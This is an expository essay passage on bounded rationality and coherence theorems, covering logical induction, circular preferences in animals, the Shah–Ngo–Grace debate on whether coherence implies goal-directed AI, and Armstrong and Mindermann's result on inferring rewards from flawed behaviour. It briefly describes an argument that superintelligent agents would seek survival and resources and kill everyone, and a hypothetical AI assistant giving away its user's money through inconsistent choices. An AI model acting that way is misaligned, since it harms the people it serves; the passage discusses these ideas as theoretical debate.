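On Monday the walker wants one cup. A second minute of thought would gain it 0.2 in expectation but lose it 0.3, and later minutes would gain even less, so it stops after one minute and picks the café by the station. On Tuesday its colleagues unexpectedly ask for five cups, which makes three minutes of thought worthwhile. This time the walker concludes that the café by the park is better. It has reversed its preference without learning anything new about either café.

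If errors on the two days are independent, the two answers will conflict 30% of the time, and Tuesday's answer will be right in three out of four of these conflicts. The walker could stay consistent by repeating Monday's choice without thinking again, but this would be worth only 7.5 on Tuesday instead of 8.1. Thinking longer on Monday would have been worthwhile only if the walker had put the chance of Tuesday's order above one in four. Otherwise, the best policy is to stop early on Monday and risk a contradiction on Tuesday.

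*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to people. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that human judgement departs systematically from logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed these biases to heuristics, which are fast but fallible strategies. Researchers have since proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths therefore derive the strategy that best solves a problem with the time and computing power a mind has. Some biases turn out to be side effects of such strategies.

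Limited resources do not explain every bias. In some experiments, people may be using habits that suit their normal environment, or pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. Researchers assume optimality mainly to search for plausible mechanisms, so a model that fits the data does not prove that people make the best possible use of their minds.

### Coherence against accuracy

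In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that bounded agents often have to choose between strategies that make them more coherent and strategies that lead to more accurate judgements or better decisions.

In his main example, car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. A buyer could always choose the cheaper car and consider safety only if the prices are equal. This rule never produces circular preferences, but it makes the buyer choose the one-star car over the four-star car to save $1,200. A more sensible rule is to choose the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. With this rule, the buyer prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper, so the preferences are circular.

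The same thing can happen with judgements of fact. To guess which of two cities is larger, people can go by the most reliable clue that separates them, such as whether a city is a national capital. To guard against a misleading clue, they can instead wait until one city is ahead by two clues. This second method is often more accurate, but Thorstad constructs a case with three cities in which it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

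Incoherence also arises when an agent uses several strategies. A shopper compares two cereals carefully, chooses Mighty Muesli and then buys it every week out of habit. Over time its boxes shrink and its price goes up. Eventually the shopper reconsiders and switches to Good Granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. A shopper who chose every week by quality alone would have been consistent, but would still be buying Mighty Muesli, which is now the worse buy.

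Thorstad says only that this trade-off is common. His evidence is a set of constructed cases, and he acknowledges that a general demonstration would require measuring the accuracy and coherence of an agent's judgements over its lifetime. A buyer choosing among three cars could score each one on price and safety together and avoid the circle with little extra effort. Thorstad's argument is stronger when the options have more features than the agent can consider.

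### The case for being as coherent as possible

Lyle Zynda and Julia Staffel defend a larger role for coherence. They argue that perfect coherence remains an ideal even if a bounded agent can't reach it, and that the agent might be rationally required to get as close to it as its limits allow. Staffel supports this with mathematical results about degrees of belief.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. The two should add up to 100%, and the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. One common measure of inaccuracy adds the squares of the errors:

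Rain: 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 for the original forecast, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for the coherent one
No rain: 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 for the original forecast, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 for the coherent one

The coherent forecast is more accurate whatever the weather. Moving halfway to it, to 65% and 45%, also improves accuracy in both cases, with scores of 0.325 and 0.725. Staffel shows that, on a range of plausible measures, any move straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs improves accuracy in every possible situation. Moving partway also reduces betting losses. At the original probabilities, the forecaster would pay $1.20 for a pair of bets certain to return $1, but at the halfway point they would pay $1.10.

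Thorstad accepts these results, though they seem to leave little room for his trade-off. They compare finished sets of beliefs, whereas he compares the procedures that produce them. Simon made the same distinction between the rationality of a decision and the rationality of the process behind it. To become more coherent, an agent has to change how it thinks, and the new procedure may produce entirely different beliefs. For example, a forecaster who switched to a crude rule might give rain a 30% chance and no rain a 70% chance. If it rains, this coherent forecast scores 0.98, which is far worse than the incoherent forecast's 0.34. Staffel's result guarantees an improvement only for moves towards the nearest coherent beliefs. Those are easy to find for two probabilities, but finding them for thousands of beliefs that bear on one another takes a lot of computation.

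The disagreement is therefore about what a bounded agent ought to do when it can become more coherent only by giving up something else, such as accuracy. Thorstad describes three replies that defenders of coherence could make. They can say that rationality requires as much coherence as possible but admit that agents often ought not to aim for it. They can insist on coherence no matter what is lost, but then they must explain why anyone should want to be rational if it means making worse decisions. Or they can count coherence as one good among several and explain how to weigh it against accuracy. A referee suggested a compromise, in which an agent first chooses a broad type of strategy and then carries it out as coherently as possible. Thorstad does not oppose this, but doubts that coherence should have complete priority even at the second stage.

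His point about procedures matters most for judging an agent from outside. An observer who finds a contradiction in the agent's beliefs can show that other beliefs would have been better, but this doesn't show that the agent could have reached them by any method within its resources.

### A market in mathematical beliefs

Coherence is hardest to achieve in mathematics, as Savage's bet on a digit of π shows. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, it is necessarily a 7, so this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Bounded agents need a weaker standard, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes one based on a market.

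In this market, the agent's probabilities are prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 40% one day, it will buy or sell shares in that statement for 40 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

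Traders are strategies for betting against the agent. A trader's shares can be valued in any way that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, across all these valuations, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can do this. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

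Yudkowsky's example of theorem A and lemma B shows how a trader can profit from incoherence. Suppose the agent prices A at 40 cents and "A and B" at 60 cents on the same day. A trader buys a share in A, sells a share in "A and B" and keeps the 20-cent difference. If the share it sold pays out, so does the share it bought, so the trader cannot lose the 20 cents. An agent that makes this mistake once loses a small amount and can still be a logical inductor. But a logical inductor must eventually stop making the mistake in any pattern that an efficient trader could recognise, because otherwise the trader's profits would have no limit.

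Dutch book arguments rule out any guaranteed loss, but Garrabrant and colleagues rule out only unlimited losses to strategies that an efficient algorithm can find. They construct an agent that meets this standard. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The agent's algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, states that for any process of deduction, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the standard.

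A logical inductor reasons in many of the ways we would want a mathematician with limited time to reason. If no efficient method predicts the later digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given later digit is a 7. If it can recognise that two claims about a program's output can't both be true, it learns to give them probabilities that total at most 100%, even before it can run the program. In the limit, its beliefs become fully coherent.

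None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. A trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days, so an agent could spend its first million days being 99% sure that 1 + 1 = 3 and still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that the guarantees on how fast it improves are poor, and that it is ultimately impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent will need for a given task.

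Yudkowsky refers to a bounded form of rationality without specifying it, and logical induction is a candidate for the part that concerns beliefs. However, any finite record of behaviour is compatible with logical induction's rule, so an observer could never show that an agent had broken it. Unlike bounded optimality, logical induction also can't be used to justify a particular mistake as a good use of limited resources. Under logical induction, an agent can provably be incoherent at every stage and still have its beliefs converge on coherent ones.

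The algorithm also does not make decisions, or even choose what to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a counterpart that chooses between options. Its agent considers hypotheses that promise high rewards. It has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. These tests can become rarer over time. For example, the agent could test a hypothesis on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On those days it might walk to a café that has been closed on every previous visit, and an observer might not understand why.

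Oesterheld and colleagues also want to cover cases, such as games, in which other agents predict what the agent will do. In these cases, the usual assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs can lead to contradictions, because the agent's surroundings may contain a description of the agent itself. The researchers prove a folk theorem, a type of game theory result that describes the range of strategies players can settle into.

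### A forager whose choices run in a circle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a strategy that maximises fitness can produce circular choices, so natural selection need not remove them. Such choices can arise because the available options affect what an animal can expect in the future, even if it does not choose them now. For example, an option can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

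A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. A hungry animal must find food within two days, and is safe once it has eaten. An exposed feeding place always has food, but predators kill 40% of visitors each day. At a middling place, predators kill 30% of visitors each day, and half of the survivors find food. A sheltered place has no predators, but only 10% of visitors find food each day. The animal has access to two of these places. If it survives the first day without eating, it can choose between the same two on the second.

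| Places available | Survival if it starts with the better choice | Survival if it starts with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and middling | Exposed: 60% | Middling: 56% |
| Middling and sheltered | Middling: 47% | Sheltered: 42% |
| Sheltered and exposed | Sheltered: 64% | Exposed: 60% |

The animal should choose exposed over middling, middling over sheltered, and sheltered over exposed. When the exposed place is available as a fallback, the animal should try the sheltered place first, since its chance of survival is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. When its only fallback is the middling place, where it has a 35% chance of surviving the second day with food, trying the sheltered place first lowers its chance of survival to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, and it does better to start at the middling place.

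This circle would not make the animal easy to exploit. Suppose a trader offered to swap permanent access to one place for permanent access to another, with no fallback. The animal would have a 60% chance of survival in the exposed place, 47% in the middling one and 19% in the sheltered one, so it would rank them in that order and refuse to trade in a circle.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston describe mechanisms other than insurance in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains one of them with the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because houses take different amounts of time to renovate, house B may be a better purchase than house A when they are the only two on the market, but the prospect of a third house can make A the better choice.

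It is unclear how often real animals make such choices. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses that found circular preferences to be relatively scarce in both people and animals. Some apparent inconsistencies also have a simpler explanation. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* emphasises that the value of an option depends on the animal's state as well as on the option itself, so a hungry animal and a well-fed one can choose differently without being incoherent. That does not explain the circular choices in the feeding example, because the animal is equally hungry in all three cases.

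Researchers have observed at least one robust circle of preferences, in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In the experiments in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The circle arises from how single sensory neurons respond to combinations of smells, which does not establish that it helps the worms survive. The result also fits poorly with one of Thorstad's supporting points, that incoherence is most often documented in relatively sophisticated animals.

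### When the incoherence would disappear

The walker that changed its mind between Monday and Tuesday has a stable flaw. As long as each minute of thought subtracts 0.3 from the value it gets from its coffee, making it think longer on Monday would not leave it better off. If each minute subtracted only 0.05, three minutes of thought would be worthwhile even for a single cup, and the walker would gain nothing by reconsidering on Tuesday. The contradiction would disappear without any change in what the walker wants. Cheaper computing power could do the same for an AI system, which is why Dai doubted that a system built to save computation would stay incoherent. Swindlers could also make longer thought on Monday worthwhile, if enough of them learned to predict the walker's hasty choices and profit from its reversals.

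The pattern of mistakes also distinguishes this walker from an aimless one. An agent that picked cafés at random would find the better one half the time, however many cups it wanted. The walker finds it 75% of the time when it wants one cup and 90% when it wants five, because it thinks longer when more is at stake. Someone who had only watched it buy single cups would underestimate how well it chooses when the decision matters more.

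## The view that behaviour alone cannot show a mistake

We can call the short-sighted walker and the taxi passenger mistaken only because the examples specify what they want. An observer who sees only behaviour has no such standard for identifying mistakes. Rohin Shah used this fact to argue against Yudkowsky's thesis that optimisation makes agents look coherent.

### A utility function for every history

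Shah's construction is short. Take any rule that tells an agent what to do after each possible history of the world so far, and define

U(history, action) = 1 if the rule prescribes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the rule scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores more per step. It therefore maximises U, whatever the rule is. (If breaking the rule could prolong the agent's life, U must also give 0 for everything after the first breach. Otherwise the agent could gain by breaking the rule once and then collecting points for longer.)

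The taxi passenger's three rides look contradictory if the passenger's preferences are about cities, but they are consistent if the passenger likes round trips. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts makes the same point about someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not swindled this person, because they wanted to see Paris and come back. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not specify what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can be an entire trip. A traveller who ranks one trip above all others, and the rest as equal, has complete and transitive preferences.

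A creature that twitches on the floor may want exactly those twitches, or it may be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case all its possible actions are equally good.

In the forum discussion of Grace's AI Impacts essay, Shah set out the argument he was attacking. Its premise is that people will build superintelligent agents. These agents would follow the principles of rationality and therefore satisfy the axioms, so an observer could describe them as maximising expected utility. The conclusion is that they would seek survival and resources and kill everyone. Shah rejects this last step because the same description fits the twitching creature, which seeks neither survival nor resources.

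Shah thinks on balance that a superintelligent AI will care about things, but he regards this as an assumption that depends on how people build it. His two doubtful cases were GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and expert systems, which apply a store of specialist rules. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply that defends a connection between coherence and goals, concedes that Shah's argument is technically sound.

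### Snapshots and histories

A defender of Yudkowsky could object that an outcome should not be an entire history. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) considers this objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and concludes that Shah is broadly right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern an agent's preferences at one moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. Most of these preferences are hypothetical. Nobody can watch an agent choose a lottery, collect the prize and then choose again under the same conditions, since winning $1 million changes how much the next prize is worth to it. Yudkowsky's thesis, however, concerns what an observer sees an agent do over time, so it needs a definition of coherence for sequences of actions, which the theorem does not provide.

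Ngo tries two definitions. In one, an outcome is a snapshot of the world at an instant. Each snapshot s has a fixed utility u(s), and its total value is

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V that any available action leads to

The agent is coherent if, for some u, it has always chosen the action with the highest expected value. The taxi passenger fails this test. If each hour in a city has a fixed utility, the best plan is to go to the favourite city and stay there, so no set of utilities explains paying to go round in circles. In the other definition, an outcome is the whole history of the world, so Shah's construction applies and no series of choices is incoherent.

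Yudkowsky's thesis therefore needs something like the snapshot definition, but there is no theorem that an agent's utility must depend on snapshots, and many ordinary goals do not. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be missing or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song has not achieved her goal if she plays only the last note and falsely believes she played the rest. People who refuse to lie care about how they reach a result as well as what it is. Drexler's proposal for AI services that use limited time and resources also restricts a process, which a snapshot cannot capture.

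The snapshot definition also assumes that the agent's utility function stays the same. No theorem requires this either, and people's goals do change, for example through brain damage. Ngo does not press this objection against advanced AI, because an agent that is better at achieving what its utility function favours would lose more if that function changed, and so has more reason to prevent the change.

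A more damaging objection is that nobody returns to the same snapshot. After three taxi rides, the passenger is older and has new memories. Being back in Berkeley is therefore a different outcome from being there at the start, so the passenger's preferences do not form a circle. People usually ignore such differences. Most would call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later. Strictly speaking, though, accepting the second offer leads to a new outcome, having an ice cream and remembering a refusal, and the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

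To avoid this result, someone has to decide which differences matter. The thesis would then say that advanced agents look coherent with respect to the features of the world that people consider important, excluding those that extend over time. Ngo argues that the theorems no longer support the thesis in this form. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directed behaviour, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the general argument. The objection about returning to the same place does not depend on those definitions, because calling a sequence of choices inconsistent always requires a rule for when two situations are the same.

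One possible rule treats two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents would distinguish between them. A trainer may care whether a robot moves boxes but not about the order of its twitches. Under this rule, no utility function can favour one order of twitches over another, so an observer can no longer suppose that the creature on the floor wants exactly the twitches it makes. But a trainer who pays for the taxis does care about the missing $150. The rule gives Yudkowsky's thesis some content, but that content comes from facts about what trainers, buyers and natural selection reward, which the axioms don't cover.

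### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent in principle. In the AI Impacts essay, she objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while the practical question is about probability. Every behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence rules none out, but a pressure towards coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely.

This reply would fail if every agent were already coherent, because the pressure would then have nothing to change. Grace therefore distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent, which depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Suppose the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has conflicting urges and no particular wish to perform this series of twitches. If Alex can notice and resolve the conflict, it will, and its behaviour will change, even though an observer could have interpreted the old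 behaviour as coherent.

Her more realistic example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. An observer can excuse this by supposing the assistant likes agreeing to things or enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But suppose it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison. Then it is giving money away by its own standards, and it has a reason to change.

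Some people doubt that an agent has preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace answers with an example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy sitting there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

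Grace also expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to want one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. The changed agent will resemble the old one but waste less, so it will pursue what it already favoured more effectively. Similarly, a company gets more done under any one chief executive than it does if it replaces them every few weeks with someone who has different plans.

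She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans are still inconsistent about the Allais paradox. Some strange preferences create no internal pressure to change because they are consistent. For example, an agent can consistently value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its owner may still want to change it, for instance if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and then finds that the agent bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

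Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what an agent's actual preferences are. She had only suggested, in a footnote, that a preference tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. In the same AI Impacts discussion, Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health, but that does not mean real people have them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that a theorem showing how to rank patients by health points would be very useful to a doctor with too many patients. Ngo agreed that it might help the doctor, but thought it would mislead someone trying to design an artificial liver.

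Shah replied that he was disputing the claim that an agent must care about something because it is intelligent. He had no objection to an argument that begins with an agent that cares about something. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, and having them strongly, by pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence pushes agents from weak goals towards strong ones. They also agreed that it probably has no effect on an agent without any goals, and that the strength of its effect in between is unclear. In a summary for AI Impacts that Shah approved, Grace wrote that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

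Shah's point therefore holds against any argument that relies only on the axioms and an agent's behaviour. Grace's point holds for agents that already have conflicting preferences and either some means of resolving them or makers who will do so. Ngo's objection remains, because an observer has to find out an agent's actual preferences to predict the effect of this pressure. The obvious way is to look for the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Hardly anyone takes seriously the utility function that rewards an agent's exact twitches, because it seems absurdly complicated next to "it has no goal" or "it is looking for food".

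### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity does not solve the problem. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world, and represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which says what the agent does in each state. The planner contains all of the agent's competence as well as all of its biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if

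p(R) = π

To give the observer every advantage, they assume that it knows the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in states that never arise, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. The observer has to work out p and R from π.

Their Theorem 1 shows that an observer with this knowledge still cannot rule out any reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. The theorem also states that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy, which is true by definition.

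Other kinds of ambiguity about rewards are milder. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how the agent ranks its options. If a perfectly rational agent's behaviour in one environment fits several goals, an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in other environments. When the planner is unknown, the goals that fit the behaviour can rank the options differently, and watching the agent in more environments does not tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

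In a simple example, the near café has two possible states, open and closed, and a walker has two possible actions, going there and staying at home, so only four policies are possible. This walker goes in both states, so on some days it walks to a closed café. With the earlier values for coffee and walking divided by ten to fit the scale, going is worth 0.7 when the café is open and −0.3 when it is closed. The table gives five readings of the walker's behaviour.

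| Reading | Reward for going if open | Reward for going if closed | Reward for staying | How the planner chooses | What a perfect planner would do with these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always goes | Anything |
| Perfect pursuit | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Go in both states |
| Perfect failure | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Stay in both states |
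| Careless coffee lover | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | Takes the highest reward, as if the café were always open | Go only if open |
| Careless coffee hater | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward, as if the café were always open | Go only if closed |

All five readings fit the policy exactly, though most people would favour the careless coffee lover. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, because anyone can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the agent. In the no-goal reading, the reward is always zero and the planner contains the entire policy. In the perfect-pursuit reading, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, which is Shah's utility function again. The perfect-failure reading reverses both the reward and the planner, so the agent wants to do the opposite of everything it does and fails every time.

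The last column shows why the choice of reading matters. Depending on which of the five readings is right, the walker without its faults might go whether the café is open or closed, only when it is open, only when it is closed, or never, which covers all four possible policies.

An error here can also be expensive for anyone who tries to help the walker. The regret of a policy is the reward that it gives up:

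regret(π, R) = the highest total of R that any policy achieves − the total of R that π achieves

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted rewards. For any policy π that the helper follows,

maximum over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × maximum over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

Suppose the helper chooses for the walker once, on a day when the café is closed. Going might be worth 1 and staying −1, or the other way round, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the helper's rule is always to send the walker, the regret may be 2. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 in either case, which is half the maximum, and no rule guarantees less. A record of the walker's past behaviour does not improve this guarantee, because every reward function is compatible with it.

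### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorems of this kind, which show that no method works if anything is possible, usually stop applying once the observer assumes that simple explanations are more likely. A scientist who sees the sun rise every day can ignore the hypothesis that it will stop next Tuesday because that hypothesis is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. They show that the degenerate readings are among the simplest by this measure.

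Every compatible planner and reward function together contain the policy, because applying one to the other produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra instructions. Going the other way, a program for the policy becomes a program for any of the three degenerate readings with a few more. Writing K for complexity,

K(policy) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a small constant
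K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant

Together these mean that no reading is much simpler than the degenerate ones. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long and each conversion takes 100 bits. Then every compatible pair is at least 999,900 bits long, and each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, so does the pair with both reversed, and describing the reversal takes only a few instructions. The careless coffee lover and the careless coffee hater are therefore about equally simple, as are a full account of a person's values and an account with every value reversed.

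Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reading most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of these people would have to say how much stronger, and for whom. The account would also depend on who was judging. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, the respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

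Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture. It may be false, since the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well represent that person's goals and compute how to act on them. But their case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible reading were the shortest, its opposite and the degenerate readings would be only slightly longer.

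How much longer one account is than another depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true account of a person's goals and biases, and every other account takes millions of characters. The simplest account in that language would be the true one. The theorem therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. Standard programming languages meet this condition, but theorists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

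The choice of language can matter even among reasonable ones. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The programs for the walker with two states are so short that a minor feature of the language could decide which is simplest. An observer who chose a language because it favoured the explanation that the walker loves coffee would already need to know that it does.

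Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Including running time does not necessarily count against the perfect-pursuit reading. Its planner would normally have to run the whole policy once for each action it considers, but if it can inspect the reward function's program, it can recognise the policy inside and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the no-goal reading, and limiting that of the planner alone favours perfect pursuit and perfect failure. Some people have suggested that the two parts should be about equally complex, but an observer can satisfy this by using the no-goal reading in half of the states and the perfect-pursuit reading in the other half.

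Looking inside the agent may help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he does have them. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

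This would give Grace the internal preferences that her argument needs, but it does not fully answer Ngo. Anyone reading Alice's procedure has to know that a certain quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning and not, say, her chance of losing. Brains have no labels to show this, and the labels in a program may be wrong.

### Beliefs that hide behind utilities

Some of the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that the agent is a perfect expected utility maximiser. Suppose a person always takes an umbrella. Its benefit if it rains and its nuisance if it stays dry could be any of these:

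| Belief in rain | Gain from the umbrella if it rains | Loss from carrying it if it is dry | Gain × probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 5 | 4/3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 20/9 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |

In each case, the umbrella is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If it rains on one day in five, the first person is well informed and the other two are badly mistaken, but all three make the same choice.

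Offering them more options does not separate them. A hooded coat that gives 60% of the umbrella's benefit and 30% of its nuisance is worth 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96 to each of them, so they all prefer the umbrella. In general, an observer can replace an agent's probabilities with any others that are above zero in the same states, as long as the utilities change to keep every product the same:

new probability × new utility = old probability × old utility

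Watching them learn does not help either, as long as they agree about the evidence. Suppose all three think dark clouds are twice as likely on a morning before rain as on other mornings. Seeing dark clouds then doubles the weight each person gives to the umbrella's benefit relative to its nuisance, so they still make identical choices.

Economists call utility state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill than to the same person in good health, so the amount of health insurance people buy does not by itself reveal how likely they think they are to fall ill. Savage's theorem identifies a single set of probabilities by requiring that each prize have the same utility in every state, but it does not show that the agent's own beliefs and values match the resulting probabilities and utilities.

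Bets illustrate the effect of the requirement. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and a person finds four rain tickets exactly as good as one dry ticket. If a dollar is worth the same to her in all weathers, she thinks rain is 20% likely. But if she spends her winnings at an outdoor market, a dollar might be worth 8/3 times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one. She would then think rain is 40% likely, since 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 8/3 = 1.6.

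To tell the three umbrella carriers apart, an observer needs choices in which the probability comes from outside. Suppose all three adopt a weather forecast's probability of rain as their own. The person with stakes of 10 and 1 will take an umbrella if the forecast gives more than a 9% chance of rain. The person with stakes of 5 and 4/3 needs more than 21%, and the one with stakes of 20/9 and 8 needs more than 78%. If the forecast is 15%, only the first will take an umbrella. This method assumes that they adopt the forecast's probability, and that the forecast doesn't affect how much they mind getting wet.

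Choices that change the probability of an event can also help. If a householder can reduce the chance of a burst pipe from 10% to 5%, the amount she will pay depends on how much worse off the burst pipe would make her. The observer must assume that she accepts those two figures. The observer could also ask people what they believe, but they may not know or may not answer honestly. Paying them for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to be honest, but it distorts their answers if money would be worth more or less to them when the event happens.

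### What a claim of error has to add

Someone who sees the walker at the door of the closed café may say that it only made a mistake. By Theorem 1, this could be said of any behaviour and any goal, so it explains nothing yet. The person also has to specify what the walker wanted, which limit kept it from getting that, and what it would do without the limit. For example, they could say that the walker wants coffee, does not check whether the café is open, and would stay at home on closed days if it saw a closure notice on its own front door.

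A sign showing whether the café is open would test these readings. If the perfect-pursuit reading is right, the walker will go even when the sign says the café is closed. If the coffee-hater reading is right, and the sign somehow cured all of the walker's faults, it would go only when the café was closed. But the test assumes that the sign changes what the walker takes into account, not what it wants. If the walker stays at home on closed days, a determined sceptic can still say that it has no interest in coffee and enjoys obeying signs.

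Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Methods that infer goals from flawed behaviour need some of them too.

Suppose a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. The purchases fit that conclusion, but they fit equally well with the view that the buyers' wants stayed the same and the advertisements overrode their judgement. To call the purchases a mistake, a critic has to assume that people still want what they wanted before they saw the advertisements.

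## How goals are inferred from mistaken behaviour

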